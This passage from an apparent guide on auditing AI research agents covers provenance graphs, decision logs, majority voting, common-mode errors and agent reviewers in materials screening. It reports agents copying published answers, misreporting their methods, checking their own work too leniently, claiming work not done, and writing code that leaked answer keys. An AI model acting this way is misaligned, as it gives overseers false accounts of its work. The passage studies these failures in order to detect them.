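| Main material for the task | Mean score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's text, at most with templates or examples | 1.5 to 3.0 | Near zero, except for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Essential code, trained models or data | 3.0 to 4.0 | 37 to 71% |
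| Finished simulation outputs to interpret | Not stated | 36 to 45% |

The gap between the first two rows is strong evidence that methods sections leave out necessary information. It does not measure the exact effect of code and data, because the rows cover different claims. A cleaner test would give the agent the same claim with and without the code and data. In a related test, an agent that read the materials but ran nothing usually understood the claim and the expected result, but often could not recover the parameters needed to run the calculation.

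The next table gives the share of all runs with each type of failure. A run can have more than one type. "Structured" is an agent that Huang and colleagues built on Sonnet 4.6, with separate stages for planning, preparation, execution and analysis.

| Failure | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Structured | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a necessary step | 47% | 52% | 59% | 41% | 66% |
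| Used a different method | 19% | 31% | 29% | 32% | 20% |
| Could not install or run the software | 14% | 29% | 40% | 26% | 16% |
| Claimed more than the results supported | 9% | 20% | 11% | 21% | 7% |
| Copied or tuned towards the paper's answer | 7% | 9% | 5% | 22% | 6% |
| Cut the model or its training too far | 2% | 12% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The labels are approximate because experts and the scoring agent agreed on them only moderately. The overall scores are more reliable. Experts scored 40 of the runs, and 80% of the agent's scores for those runs were within one point of theirs.

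Some of these failures may not be visible in a final report. In one run, an agent matched the published number almost exactly but had calculated it on a different subset of the data, which was clear only from the run's files. Copying the paper's answer into a script also produces a perfect match, so an auditor who compares only the final numbers would count the copied answer as a success.

All four models are now well behind the best ones, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher. Newer models are better at guessing the standard choice when a paper omits a setting, but they cannot determine an unusual choice that the paper does not report.

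The pipeline using the small local model mentioned above audited 57 papers on pentagonal materials, which are sheets of atoms arranged in five-sided rings. It found that only 19 reported every setting needed to repeat the calculation, such as the functional, the k-point mesh and the convergence thresholds.

That share is a rough estimate. The model found only 67% of the settings that an expert found in a sample of the papers, and it did not read supplementary files, where journals often put such details. That omission may be why 59% of the preprints counted as complete, compared with 22% of the journal versions. But the pipeline and the expert disagreed about whether a paper was complete in only 5 of 25 cases, and those errors nearly cancelled out.

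More importantly, even a complete methods section did not fully specify the calculation. The papers almost never came with relaxed coordinates, so the pipeline started from idealised structures and relaxed them again. Where the structure kept its shape, the recalculated cell lengths differed from the published ones by 2.3% on average, partly because the pipeline used a different DFT program. But one carbon sheet, whose cell should have been square, became 18.6% longer in one direction. It had relaxed into a different structure, so the recalculation could not test the published result. Depositing the relaxed coordinates in a file of a few kilobytes would have prevented this.

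### The provenance graph for Li7NbO6

AiiDA, an open-source workflow manager, avoids such gaps by recording calculations as they run. It automatically saves the inputs, the outputs, the logic of the workflow and details of each job (Yakutovich, Hollas and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating discovery across scientific disciplines through reproducible workflows with AiiDAlab*).

Thakur, Ercole and Marzari (2026), in *Novel fast Li-ion conductors for solid-state electrolytes from first-principles*, used AiiDA to screen more than 30,000 lithium compounds for solid-state batteries. They published the graph for one of the best candidates, Li7NbO6. Its nodes are pieces of data, calculations, and the workflows that launched those calculations. Links connect each calculation to its inputs and outputs, and each workflow to the calculations it started and the results it returned. For Li7NbO6, the record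 runs as follows:

1. **Import.** AiiDA reads the structure file, entry S1818764 in the Materials Platform for Data Science (MPDS), and other software corrects and standardises it.
2. **Band gap.** A DFT calculation takes the structure, the pseudopotentials and the settings as inputs. It gives a gap of 3.58 eV, well above the screen's minimum of 1 eV.
3. **Relaxation.** Another calculation relaxes the cell, to test whether relaxing changes the band gap much.
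4. **Fitting.** The next workflow prepares the pinball model, which treats lithium ions as charged balls moving through a rigid frame of the other atoms. It calculates the frame's electron density, moves the lithium ions at random and adjusts the model's coefficients until its forces match those from DFT.
5. **Refinement.** A long simulation with the model supplies new lithium positions, which the workflow uses to adjust the coefficients again. It repeats this until they stop changing.
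6. **Final simulation.** A last run with the converged coefficients gives the rate at which lithium moves through the crystal.

The links never lead back to an earlier node, so each round of refinement adds new nodes and leaves the old ones in place. A reader can follow the links backwards from the final rate to the pseudopotential for niobium. If someone later finds a fault in a pseudopotential, as happened with ytterbium in the Materials Project, they could search forwards from its node to find every result that depends on it.

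The published picture stops before the paper's main result for this compound, a conductivity of about 5 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature. That comes from later simulations with full DFT forces, which gave 77 mS/cm at 500 kelvin and an activation energy of 0.21 eV. Anyone can check the final step by hand:

Conductivity at 300 K = 77 × (500/300) × exp[−(0.21/k)(1/300 − 1/500)] ≈ 5 mS/cm

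Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. The exact structure also matters. Another group had reported a conductivity of only 0.008 mS/cm for Li7NbO6, and Thakur and colleagues attribute the difference to that group's material having the same formula but a different crystal structure.

The paper's tables show why automatic records are safer than typed ones. They list Li10BrN3, Li2B3PO8 and Li4Mo3O8 under the same MPDS identifier, S1614518. At most one of these entries can be right, and the others are probably copying mistakes. Readers can't tell from the tables alone which structures the group used, but the import records in its deposited data should show this.

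### Decisions that the graph leaves out

The graph also does not contain the reasons for the group's choices. Thakur and colleagues relaxed only a fraction of the structures because, in their test, skipping relaxation caused only 6 of 316 structures to be wrongly classified as insulators. They left Li4CO4 off their list of promising materials because it is a theoretical high-pressure structure that might decompose under normal conditions, even though it had the lowest activation energy of the nine finalists. Readers know these reasons because the researchers gave them in the paper. When an agent makes such choices, the only explanation may be in a transcript that nobody saved.

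Alnasir therefore argues that when a model chooses between several tasks, the record needs to include the model's version, the exact input it received, its settings, any estimate of confidence, the decision rule and the action that followed, as well as the order of the tasks. He describes PROV-AGENT, an extension of a general web standard for provenance, which links an agent's prompts, responses and decisions to the rest of the workflow. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent's record should contain.

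Saving the prompt that the harness sent is not always enough for an audit. In the small-model audit, the software that ran the model silently cut off the beginning of the prompt for 9 of 69 papers. An auditor reading the prompt as sent would have thought that the model had received the missing text.

Who writes the log also matters, because an agent may misreport its own method, as the one in the defect study did. In *K-Dense BYOK*, separate software writes one line for every tool call, and any later change to a line leaves a trace. The software labels a link between files as "declared" if the model's output is the only evidence for it, and never upgrades that label. Such a log would expose a misreported method.

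### Recording a human-agent team at an X-ray source

The most detailed record of agents' decisions comes from a physical experiment. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist worked with a team of agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map films of nanoparticles. One agent led the team, while others ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents.

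Afterwards, a pipeline built on Claude Opus 5.5 turned these transcripts into a structured record. It first labelled the purpose of each message with the sender hidden. From the relevant messages it extracted ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and credited each to a participant. It then linked decisions to the ideas and evidence behind them, and corrections to whoever made, caught and fixed the error. Finally, it searched for what became of each idea, including whether it was adopted, postponed or declined. This keeps rejected options and human approvals in the record. At least two of three checks by the model had to agree on each link.

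| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1,362 | 1,881 | 1,551 |
| Tokens in those messages | 1.9 million | 2.1 million | 2.6 million |
| Decisions | 467 | 696 | 470 |
| Share made by the scientist | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Scientist's decisions with a confirmed code change | 63 of 178 | 84 of 216 | 79 of 163 |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made about a third of the decisions. A log of activity alone would have badly understated the scientist's role.

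One of the corrections shows that a record should include a setting's effect as well as its value. The scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent found and fixed the error in the code.

The links are less certain than the messages themselves. A human annotator checked samples of complete chains of events and confirmed 62 to 86% of them, depending on the type of chain and the session. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79 to 94%. Links between a decision and the idea behind it, which explain why someone made the decision, failed these checks most often. This is a good reason for agents to record their options and reasons when they decide, instead of leaving a later reader to work them out. Luthra and colleagues cite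 microscopy work by Kalinin and others, who could not fully recover such reasons from instrument records.

The paper's record of the software is also incomplete, because it gives the model's reasoning effort in the first session as "not logged". It does list the versions of the harness, Claude Code, which went from 2.1.206 in the first session to 2.1.226 in the third and changed during the third session.

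### A log entry for one decision

The entry below is invented. It uses AB, the compound from the beginning of this reference that was 25 meV/atom above the hull, and assumes that the screen's protocol drops any compound more than 20 meV/atom above the hull.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 412; 3 December 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Link to the log | Hash of entry 411, so that later changes are visible |
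| Question | Keep AB for further calculations? |
| Model | example-model-2026-11-02, temperature 1, high reasoning effort |
| Harness | Version 3.4.1, with a hash of the instruction files |
| Input | Saved copy of the text that the model received, after any shortening |
| Evidence | 25 meV/atom, from calculation 8831; competing phases from database release 2026-10 |
| Rule | Protocol 3: drop anything above 20 meV/atom |
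| Options | Drop AB; keep it; recompute it with a second functional |
| Agent's proposal | Keep AB and recompute it with a second functional |
| Reason (declared by the agent) | The margin is smaller than the typical error of the functional |
| Approval | M. Keller approved the exception at 14:31, after viewing the hull plot |
| Action (observed by the harness) | Job 9017 submitted at 14:32 with the second functional |
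| Outcome | Added later: entry 455 drops AB, which came out 41 meV/atom above the hull |

The proposal and the action have separate rows because they can differ. The small-model audit similarly logs what each agent proposed, what the code finally applied, and which check changed the proposal. The agent should fill in only the options, the proposal and the reason. The harness can fill in almost everything else, but the person who gives the approval has to enter it.

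The evidence row links this log to the provenance graph. An auditor can trace calculation 8831 back to its structure and settings in AiiDA, and trace job 9017 forward to see what the decision changed.

### Costs and limits

Keeping such a log takes very little computing. In *CADAQUES* (Bravo-Abad, 2026), a framework that records the resources used by an agent's queries and decisions, logging added tens of microseconds per step, about a thousandth of the time the quickest query took. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) proposes that software on large machines hold log messages in memory and send them separately, so that logging does not delay calculations.

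The 6.6 million tokens of messages from the X-ray sessions would fit into roughly 26 megabytes, but simulation outputs can be far larger, and computing centres often delete temporary files on a schedule. Yakutovich and colleagues describe a function in AiiDA that moves chosen files to permanent storage and keeps their links. For most materials in a screen, it is probably enough to keep the inputs, the final structure and the main results, since someone can recompute the rest. It makes sense to keep everything for the finalists.

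Licences are a more awkward obstacle. About 22,000 of the 30,000 structures in the lithium screen came from MPDS and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which charge for access and restrict republication. All nine finalists came from these two sources. Where a licence forbids publishing the original file, a group can publish the file's identifier and hash instead. Another subscriber can then download the entry and confirm that it matches, but a reader without a subscription cannot download it. Security rules can also limit what a group publishes. The X-ray team published only a cleaned excerpt of its audit record and shares the rest on request, subject to the laboratory's policy.

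A complete log may also be too long for anyone to read. At normal reading speed, the messages from the X-ray sessions would take about 330 hours to read, while the experiments took a little over 50. Software therefore has to select the entries that a person should see, such as exceptions to the protocol and decisions that changed the shortlist. Flagging every correction would not work, because a reviewer would soon ignore a warning that always appears. In the small-model audit, the code corrected all 17 proposals from the agent that wrote input settings, because the agent used the notation of scientific papers instead of the program's syntax.

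Simple automatic comparisons can be more useful. The same pipeline labels each output with the configuration that produced it, and the labels showed that its 12 final verification records came from three configurations, which nobody would have noticed from the results.

The reason an agent gives for a decision is the least reliable part of the record. A model can write a sensible explanation for a choice it actually made because of something else in the prompt, or because it remembered a published answer, as agents probably did in the gene-activity test. The explanation is still worth saving because an auditor can test it. If the agent's stated reason for keeping AB is that the margin was small, the auditor can change the margin in the saved input from 25 to 150 meV/atom and run the same model several times. If the model still keeps AB and gives a new reason, the margin probably did not determine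 the original choice.

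## What repeated runs and second agents can and cannot catch

An obvious remedy for an unreliable agent is to run it several times and take the answer that most runs give. Suppose each of three runs is wrong with probability p = 0.2 and the errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two of the runs are:

P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The vote cuts the error rate by about half, and more runs cut it further. If the errors are instead common-mode, meaning they come from something all the runs share, such as a faulty structure file, then either every run is wrong or none is. The majority is then still wrong 20% of the time, however many runs there are. Most screens probably have errors of both kinds, so the middle column below assumes a 0.1 chance that a shared source makes every run wrong.

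| Number of runs | All errors independent | Half of the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.200 |
| 11 | 0.012 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The formula slightly overstates the risk from independent errors, because two runs that make unrelated mistakes usually give different wrong answers, which makes the error visible as a split vote. Disagreement between runs is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is harder to interpret because correct results and common-mode errors both produce it.

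### Sixteen agents and one faulty structure

The best test of this in materials research is an experiment that Kim ran at KAIST, a South Korean university, around the start of September 2026. Sixteen sessions of Claude Opus 5 received the same frozen database of 12,499 MOFs and had to find the best one for storing methane. No session had information about the others. Each had a week, $280 to spend on the model and 1,610 processor-hours, about 7% of what simulating the whole database would take.

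The agents compared materials by deliverable capacity, which is the gas that a tank filled with the material could actually supply:

Deliverable capacity = methane held at 65 bar − methane held at 5.8 bar

The agents calculated methane capacity, in cubic centimetres of gas per cubic centimetre of framework (cm³/cm³), by classical Monte Carlo simulation instead of DFT. The program adds, moves and removes methane molecules at random inside a rigid framework until the average amount settles. The best credible materials in earlier research have capacities of about 190 to 200 cm³/cm³.

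Kim randomly assigned eight of 16 agents to work under seven enforced checks. Two were capacity thresholds, and three covered the sanity of the structure, the simulation protocol and the handling of modified structures. The last two were a fresh run of the final result and audits of randomly chosen structures. The other eight agents received the same scientific advice without enforcement.

All eight checked agents recalculated their main result from saved files before reporting it, compared with one of the eight unchecked agents. But seven of the checked agents and all eight unchecked ones named the same copper framework as the best material, with capacities between 206.7 and 207.2. The remaining checked agent chose a sound material only because it had never examined the copper framework's entry.

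The database entry was incomplete because the curation that prepared the file for simulation had removed large anions of boron and chlorine along with the solvent. In the published crystal, these anions sit between flat, positively charged sheets that contain copper. The simulations treated the empty space as pores, which put the entry about 7 cm³/cm³ above the best material with a sound structure.

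Rerunning the calculation could not reveal the missing anions, because the second run used the same file. One checked agent repeated its simulation with a new random seed, got a value that differed from the first by only about 5% of the stated uncertainty, and passed every enforced audit. The simulation treated methane as a neutral sphere and ignored electric charges, so it ran normally on a framework with missing anions and produced no warning.

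If each agent had independently been wrong with probability 0.2, the chance of at least fifteen wrong answers would have been less than one in a billion. When nearly all agents agree on a wrong answer, their errors almost always have a shared cause.

### Warning signs that the agents explained away

At least ten agents recorded something odd about the copper framework, such as bare copper atoms, a very low density, an unusually large empty volume or sheets with nothing connecting them. They took these features as reasons for its high capacity. That was plausible because good methane-storage materials are light and porous, but the same features can mean that part of the crystal is missing.

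One checked agent nearly found the fault. It wrote its own chemistry check and correctly counted a charge of +8 on the four copper centres in the cell. It then balanced the charge with negative groups that were not in the file, probably because it expected such a compound to contain them. The charge accounting described earlier would have rejected the entry if the agent had counted only the atoms present.

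No agent tested its tools on chemistry known from outside the database. Kim had done so before the experiment, with a charge audit that gave exactly zero for 70 frameworks of a well-understood type. The audit then flagged 406 database entries, six of which had enough false pore volume to distort the screen. The agents did not have this audit and could not install the usual materials software, so they were worse equipped than many real groups. Still, the +8 count suggests that an agent could do the necessary sum without either.

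### What the sixteen agents got right

Apart from the faulty entry, the agents' results were impressive. Eleven agents reported the same sound material, another copper framework, and ten of those agents supplied separate high-accuracy values for it, between 198.9 and 200.1. Kim's reference calculation gave 199.4 ± 1.3. That calculation covered 2,344 sound structures, including the most porous ones, and each of the nine with the highest capacities had been reported by at least one agent.

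The agents reached these materials by different routes. Some trained a model on a small sample and simulated the structures it ranked highest, while others ran quick, rough simulations on thousands of structures. The reported searches ranged from 106 to 5,006 structures, with almost no correlation (0.10) between the number screened and the number of top-ten materials found. This is good evidence that the agents missed little in this database. It is weaker evidence of how much methane the real materials hold, because the reference calculation used the same simulation program and rigid frameworks as the agents.

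Kim also calculated what three agents chosen at random from the sixteen would have found. There is a 98% chance that at least one would report the best sound material, but a majority would be certain to name the faulty one. A group that runs several agents should therefore ask each for a ranked list and not only a winner, so that the rest of the list is still useful if someone later finds a fault in the first entry. Only nine of the sixteen agents supplied such a list without being asked.

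The experiment could not show whether enforced checks improve conclusions in general, because almost every agent picked the same entry, which left no room for the two groups to differ. It does show that these seven checks miss this kind of fault. It also involved only one model, one database and a fairly simple classical simulation. Nobody can repeat it exactly, because the transcripts record only a model name that the provider may attach to a different version.

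The checks may also have reduced exploration. Kim counted 17 exploratory acts by the unchecked agents and 10 by the checked ones, such as modifying structures or trying to disprove their own claims. The unchecked agents built 2,207 hypothetical structures, though a single agent built most of these, and the checked agents built 46. Neither comparison is strong evidence (p = 0.14 for the first), but it is plausible that checking left less budget for exploration, because twelve of the sixteen agents used up their spending limit.

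### Kinds of independence

Whether a second result adds anything to the first depends on what changed between them. The table ranks the possible changes roughly from least to most independent.

| What changes | Errors it can expose | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Chance variation in a simulation | The agent's choices, the software and the data |
| Session of the same agent | Slips and choices that vary between runs | The model's habits, the software and the data |
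| Model | Mistakes typical of one model | Much of the training material, the software and the data |
| Program or level of theory | Software bugs, bad pseudopotentials, the faults of one functional | The structure, and any approximation that both methods make |
| Source of the data | Missing atoms, wrong phases, missing competing compounds | The interpretation of the result |
| Calculation to experiment | Any error that changes the measured property | The assumptions used to interpret the measurement |

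Running the model again in a new session does not help if it makes the same mistake nearly every time. For example, a vote among Paimon's 100 lithium scripts would have chosen the mistake that 99 of them shared. The sixteen KAIST agents differed only in their seeds and sessions, so they could confirm the search but not the data.

A different model is a more independent check than the same model, but its errors still often overlap with the first model's. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading agents, points out that Condorcet's jury theorem, which justifies voting, requires voters to err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, which weakens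 the case for having the best models check one another. In computational materials science, agents built on different models also wrote the same faulty input files, as described earlier.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote probably also lost some accuracy because it counted weak and strong models equally.

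Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority. This trade-off suits a screen because an agent can send undecided cases to someone else.

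Repeating a calculation at *another level of theory* exposes an error only if the two methods fail differently. For carbon monoxide on platinum, PBE and LDA both predict the wrong adsorption site, so an agent that compared them would become more confident in a wrong answer. Comparing PBE with TB-mBJ for the band gap of Sr2ZnP2 was informative because the two do not share a bias.

Checking the faulty copper framework against its published crystal structure would have exposed the error, since the published structure includes the anions. A different simulation program would not have helped, and neither would DFT, which also runs normally when anions are missing. A second database might not have helped either if it had copied the entry from the first. A more independent check can also be faster, since comparing the file with the original paper takes minutes, while a DFT calculation on a large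 MOF can take days.

An experiment can expose errors from every earlier stage, but it rarely identifies their source. If a sample of the copper framework held much less methane than predicted, the cause could be an error in the structure file or the simulation, or a poorly made sample.

### Second agents as reviewers

A second agent can review the work instead of repeating it. How useful the review is depends heavily on what the agent is shown.

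*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers of code, some of which rested on an assumption that did not hold. Each model reviewed 2,180 items, half of them wrong and half correct. The lenient reviewers, which included four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code. The strict ones, all from OpenAI, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code. A simple score for a reviewer is

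J = share of wrong work rejected − share of correct work rejected

None of the ten models scored above 0.15 on a scale where a reviewer that rejects at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Switching from a lenient reviewer to a strict one would mostly replace missed errors with false alarms.

A second model can find errors that another review by the first would miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the author's own model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The reviewer's quality seemed to matter as much as its independence. Small models from another family did no better than the author's own model, and two reviews by a top model from another family did about as well as the mixed pair.

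Reviewers do far better when they can compare a claim with a record of the work. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) took 50 claims from an agent's report and falsified 25 to make the results look better. An audit agent with access to the full record of the run identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965. However, this was easier than finding a common-mode error, because each false claim contradicted the record. In the KAIST experiment, the records fully supported the reported capacity of 207, so an auditor of this kind would have approved it.

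A reviewing agent can also share the assumptions of the agent whose work it checks. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein-design competition team that gave the review to a separate agent. This helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents worked from the same assumptions.

### Integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers

Agents often check their own work too leniently. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to carry out 15 unpublished research ideas. Most of the ideas came from scientists at US national laboratories, and several concerned machine-learning potentials. The scientists approved a list of conditions that each agent's paper had to meet. The agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it to review and improve its work, for up to five rounds.

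GPT-6 Astra then graded each of the 135 papers four times, with access to the code and logs. No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, which requires every item to be correct. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two papers presented typed-in results as computed ones.

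The total of 114 is a poor guide to the best current models because results varied widely. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the script that launched them. It then wrote a program to check that everything had finished, but used the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. This was a common-mode error on a small scale, since the check and the work relied on the same faulty list. A materials agent could make the same mistake by checking its finished jobs against the queue instead of the list of materials that passed the previous filter.

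In 34 of the 64 runs, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and continued anyway. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to develop a better machine-learning potential, but its method did worse than the old one on all three metals it was supposed to transfer to. After many attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper and honestly reported the shortfall. Another review of the paper would not have made the method work.

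The grades also depend on the judge. Experts who read some of the papers agreed with all 41 automatic judgments about whether a paper had met its goal, but they were not asked to check the integrity grades. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents highest, so the broad ranking seems sound, but the number of failures is much less certain.

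Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers to the agents' files. People labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers and found that 53 were results without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, quantity or model, such as a standard deviation reported as an error, and the other six were missing from the files. A program that only searches the files for a reported number would therefore accept most of the unsupported results.

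A better checker, built without a language model, compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the search with the last digits slightly changed, and certifies the number only if the real value matches better than every altered one. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the properly supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Both methods accepted 52 of the numbers held back for testing, and 51 of those were correct. Two checks that work in different ways can be much more convincing than two opinions from similar models. However, the program left most numbers uncertified, and more than half of those were fine. An uncertified number needs a closer look, but the lack of certification isn't evidence of an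 error.

### Checkers that run the code

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far, which Maier (2026) describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recalculated main findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

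Agents that only read a paper did much worse. In a journal that one group of agents founded, text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. J, the measure above, was therefore 11/16 − 10/16, or about 0.06, which means that reading the text barely helped the referees tell defective drafts from corrected ones.

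During an outage, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the right answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own code, found leaked answers and withdrew its paper. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

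A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A major criticism was right about half the time, so it is worth testing but is not enough reason to reject a paper. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each.

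Running the code did not solve every problem. According to Maier, many of the agents used the same family of models and shared blind spots. They were also much worse at interpreting results than at checking them. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof of no effect. Some agents also mistook thousands of rejected server requests for a scientific finding. A similar mistake in a materials screen would be to treat failed calculations as evidence that a group of compounds is unstable.

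A reviewer could check most of these studies by running a program on one computer. Rerunning the analysis scripts from a DFT screen is just as easy, but repeating all the DFT calculations would take as much computing time as the original screen.

### Trying to refute a result

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that agents should first try to refute their own claims. A result that does not come from an experiment would be incomplete until it includes the agent's best attempt to break it. Reviewers would also receive a runnable code package and use their own agents to attack the main claim.

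Their argument is mainly about how much work an analysis takes. An agent can try many reasonable analyses until one gives a publishable result, and the reader sees only that one. Scientists have long known that they should try to disprove their claims, but doing so took time they could spend on another paper. If an agent can now produce an analysis with almost no effort, it can produce a refutation just as easily, so there is less excuse for leaving it out.

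To show the danger, Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none, using only defensible methods. Both succeeded. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while the second found practically no difference (p = 0.855).

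The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second analysis was less precise, and its 95% confidence interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The example still shows that an agent can produce either headline result on request, but a good refuter should compare the estimates and their uncertainties as well as check whether each is significant.

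The proposal is reasonable for materials screens, but the KAIST experiment shows that a general instruction to refute is not enough. Five of the sixteen agents ran a test that could have disproved their own claim, and none of them discovered that the copper framework was incomplete. The tests need to cover each part of the work that could be wrong. For that framework, an agent could have:

1. compared the formula in the file with the one in the original paper
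2. added up the charges of the atoms actually present
3. put the anions back and repeated the simulation
4. repeated the simulation with a different model of the forces between methane and the framework

The first two take minutes, and either would probably have been enough. The fourth most resembles an ordinary robustness test, but it would have left the fault in place.

Refutation can also take longer than Fa and Culjak suggest. Their estimate suits the analysis of existing data, but a second set of DFT calculations can take longer than the first. An agent should therefore run the quickest tests first and save the slow ones for the final candidates.

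Sound results can fail tests too. If an agent runs 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of sound results will fail at least one. A reviewer as strict as those in *BOBA* would reject 8 to 12 of every 20 sound candidates. A failed test should therefore lead to closer examination before anyone removes the material, and the agent should report how many tests it ran.

POPPER, a system that Fa and Culjak discuss, combines many tests while controlling the error rate. It designs a series of tests for a hypothesis and converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is false. The system can multiply the e-values after each test and accept the hypothesis when the product reaches 20. This procedure accepts a false hypothesis at most 5% of the time, even if the system decides after each test whether to continue.

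POPPER matched PhD-level bioinformaticians at validating hypotheses and took much less time, but it works only with existing databases. Its guarantee assumes that each test is valid, so a fault in the data can invalidate all of them at once. For this reason, Fa and Culjak treat an agent's result as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. They expect agents to eventually run these experiments in automated laboratories.

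## Where human review is needed

Automatic checks and reviews by a second agent do not settle some questions, such as whether a screen uses the right criteria or whether a strange result is an error. A review gate is a point where work stops until a program, another agent or a person approves it. Experts have little time, so a group has to choose which gates need a person and what to show that person.

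### Seven places for a human gate

| Gate | What the reviewer must see | What a wrong approval costs |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and criteria | The question in plain words, the reason for each cutoff, and any known good materials that fail | The screen answers a different question and rejects good materials that nobody looks at again |
| Source data | The database release, the query, and some structures next to their original papers | Every later result for the affected materials is wrong |
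| Protocol | The settings, the convergence tests and a comparison with measured materials | The group may have to repeat all the calculations |
| Pilot batch | Full results for a few varied materials, including failures | The whole computing budget goes into a faulty workflow |
| Anomalies | The raw output, the expected range and the agent's response | An error enters the ranking, or a real discovery drops out |
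| Shortlist | Each material's structure, margins and warnings, and a result from an independent method | A laboratory spends weeks on a material that cannot work |
| Claim | The exact wording, the evidence for it and any tests that failed | Other groups build on a false result |

A reviewer who sees only a cutoff can easily approve a bad one. For a carbon-capture screen, Chen and colleagues, who built DREAMS-MOF, set the minimum pore opening at 2.4 Å rather than 3.3 Å, which is about the width usually given to a carbon dioxide molecule in gas simulations. The 3.3 Å limit seems obvious, but they tested it on CALF-20, a commercial material known to work, and found that it would exclude this material.

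The choice of source data can matter as much as anything the agent does later. For Catalyst-Agent's search for carbon dioxide catalysts, Chandrasekhar and colleagues supplied structures from a database of surface reactions and filtered them by hand. Five of the 13 materials passed. When the agent chose materials itself without web search, none of 30 passed. The researchers conclude that this search needs good outside sources of candidates. Because people chose the database and filtered its structures, their decisions probably account for much of the agent's success.

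An agent can make anomalies much easier to review. Pires and colleagues asked their agent whether the barium–zirconium–sulfur system contained an undiscovered compound. It found Ba4ZrS6 in the database, but that compound's low energy put Ba2ZrS4, which chemists have already made, 7 meV/atom above the hull. The agent pointed out this conflict with experiment. It also noted that the reaction that would decide between the two compounds releases only 18 meV/atom, much less than the typical error of 83 meV/atom in calculated formation energies of sulfides, and proposed running that reaction in the laboratory. A person still has to decide whether the test is worth the time, but has the information to do so.

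### Sixteen interventions in one study

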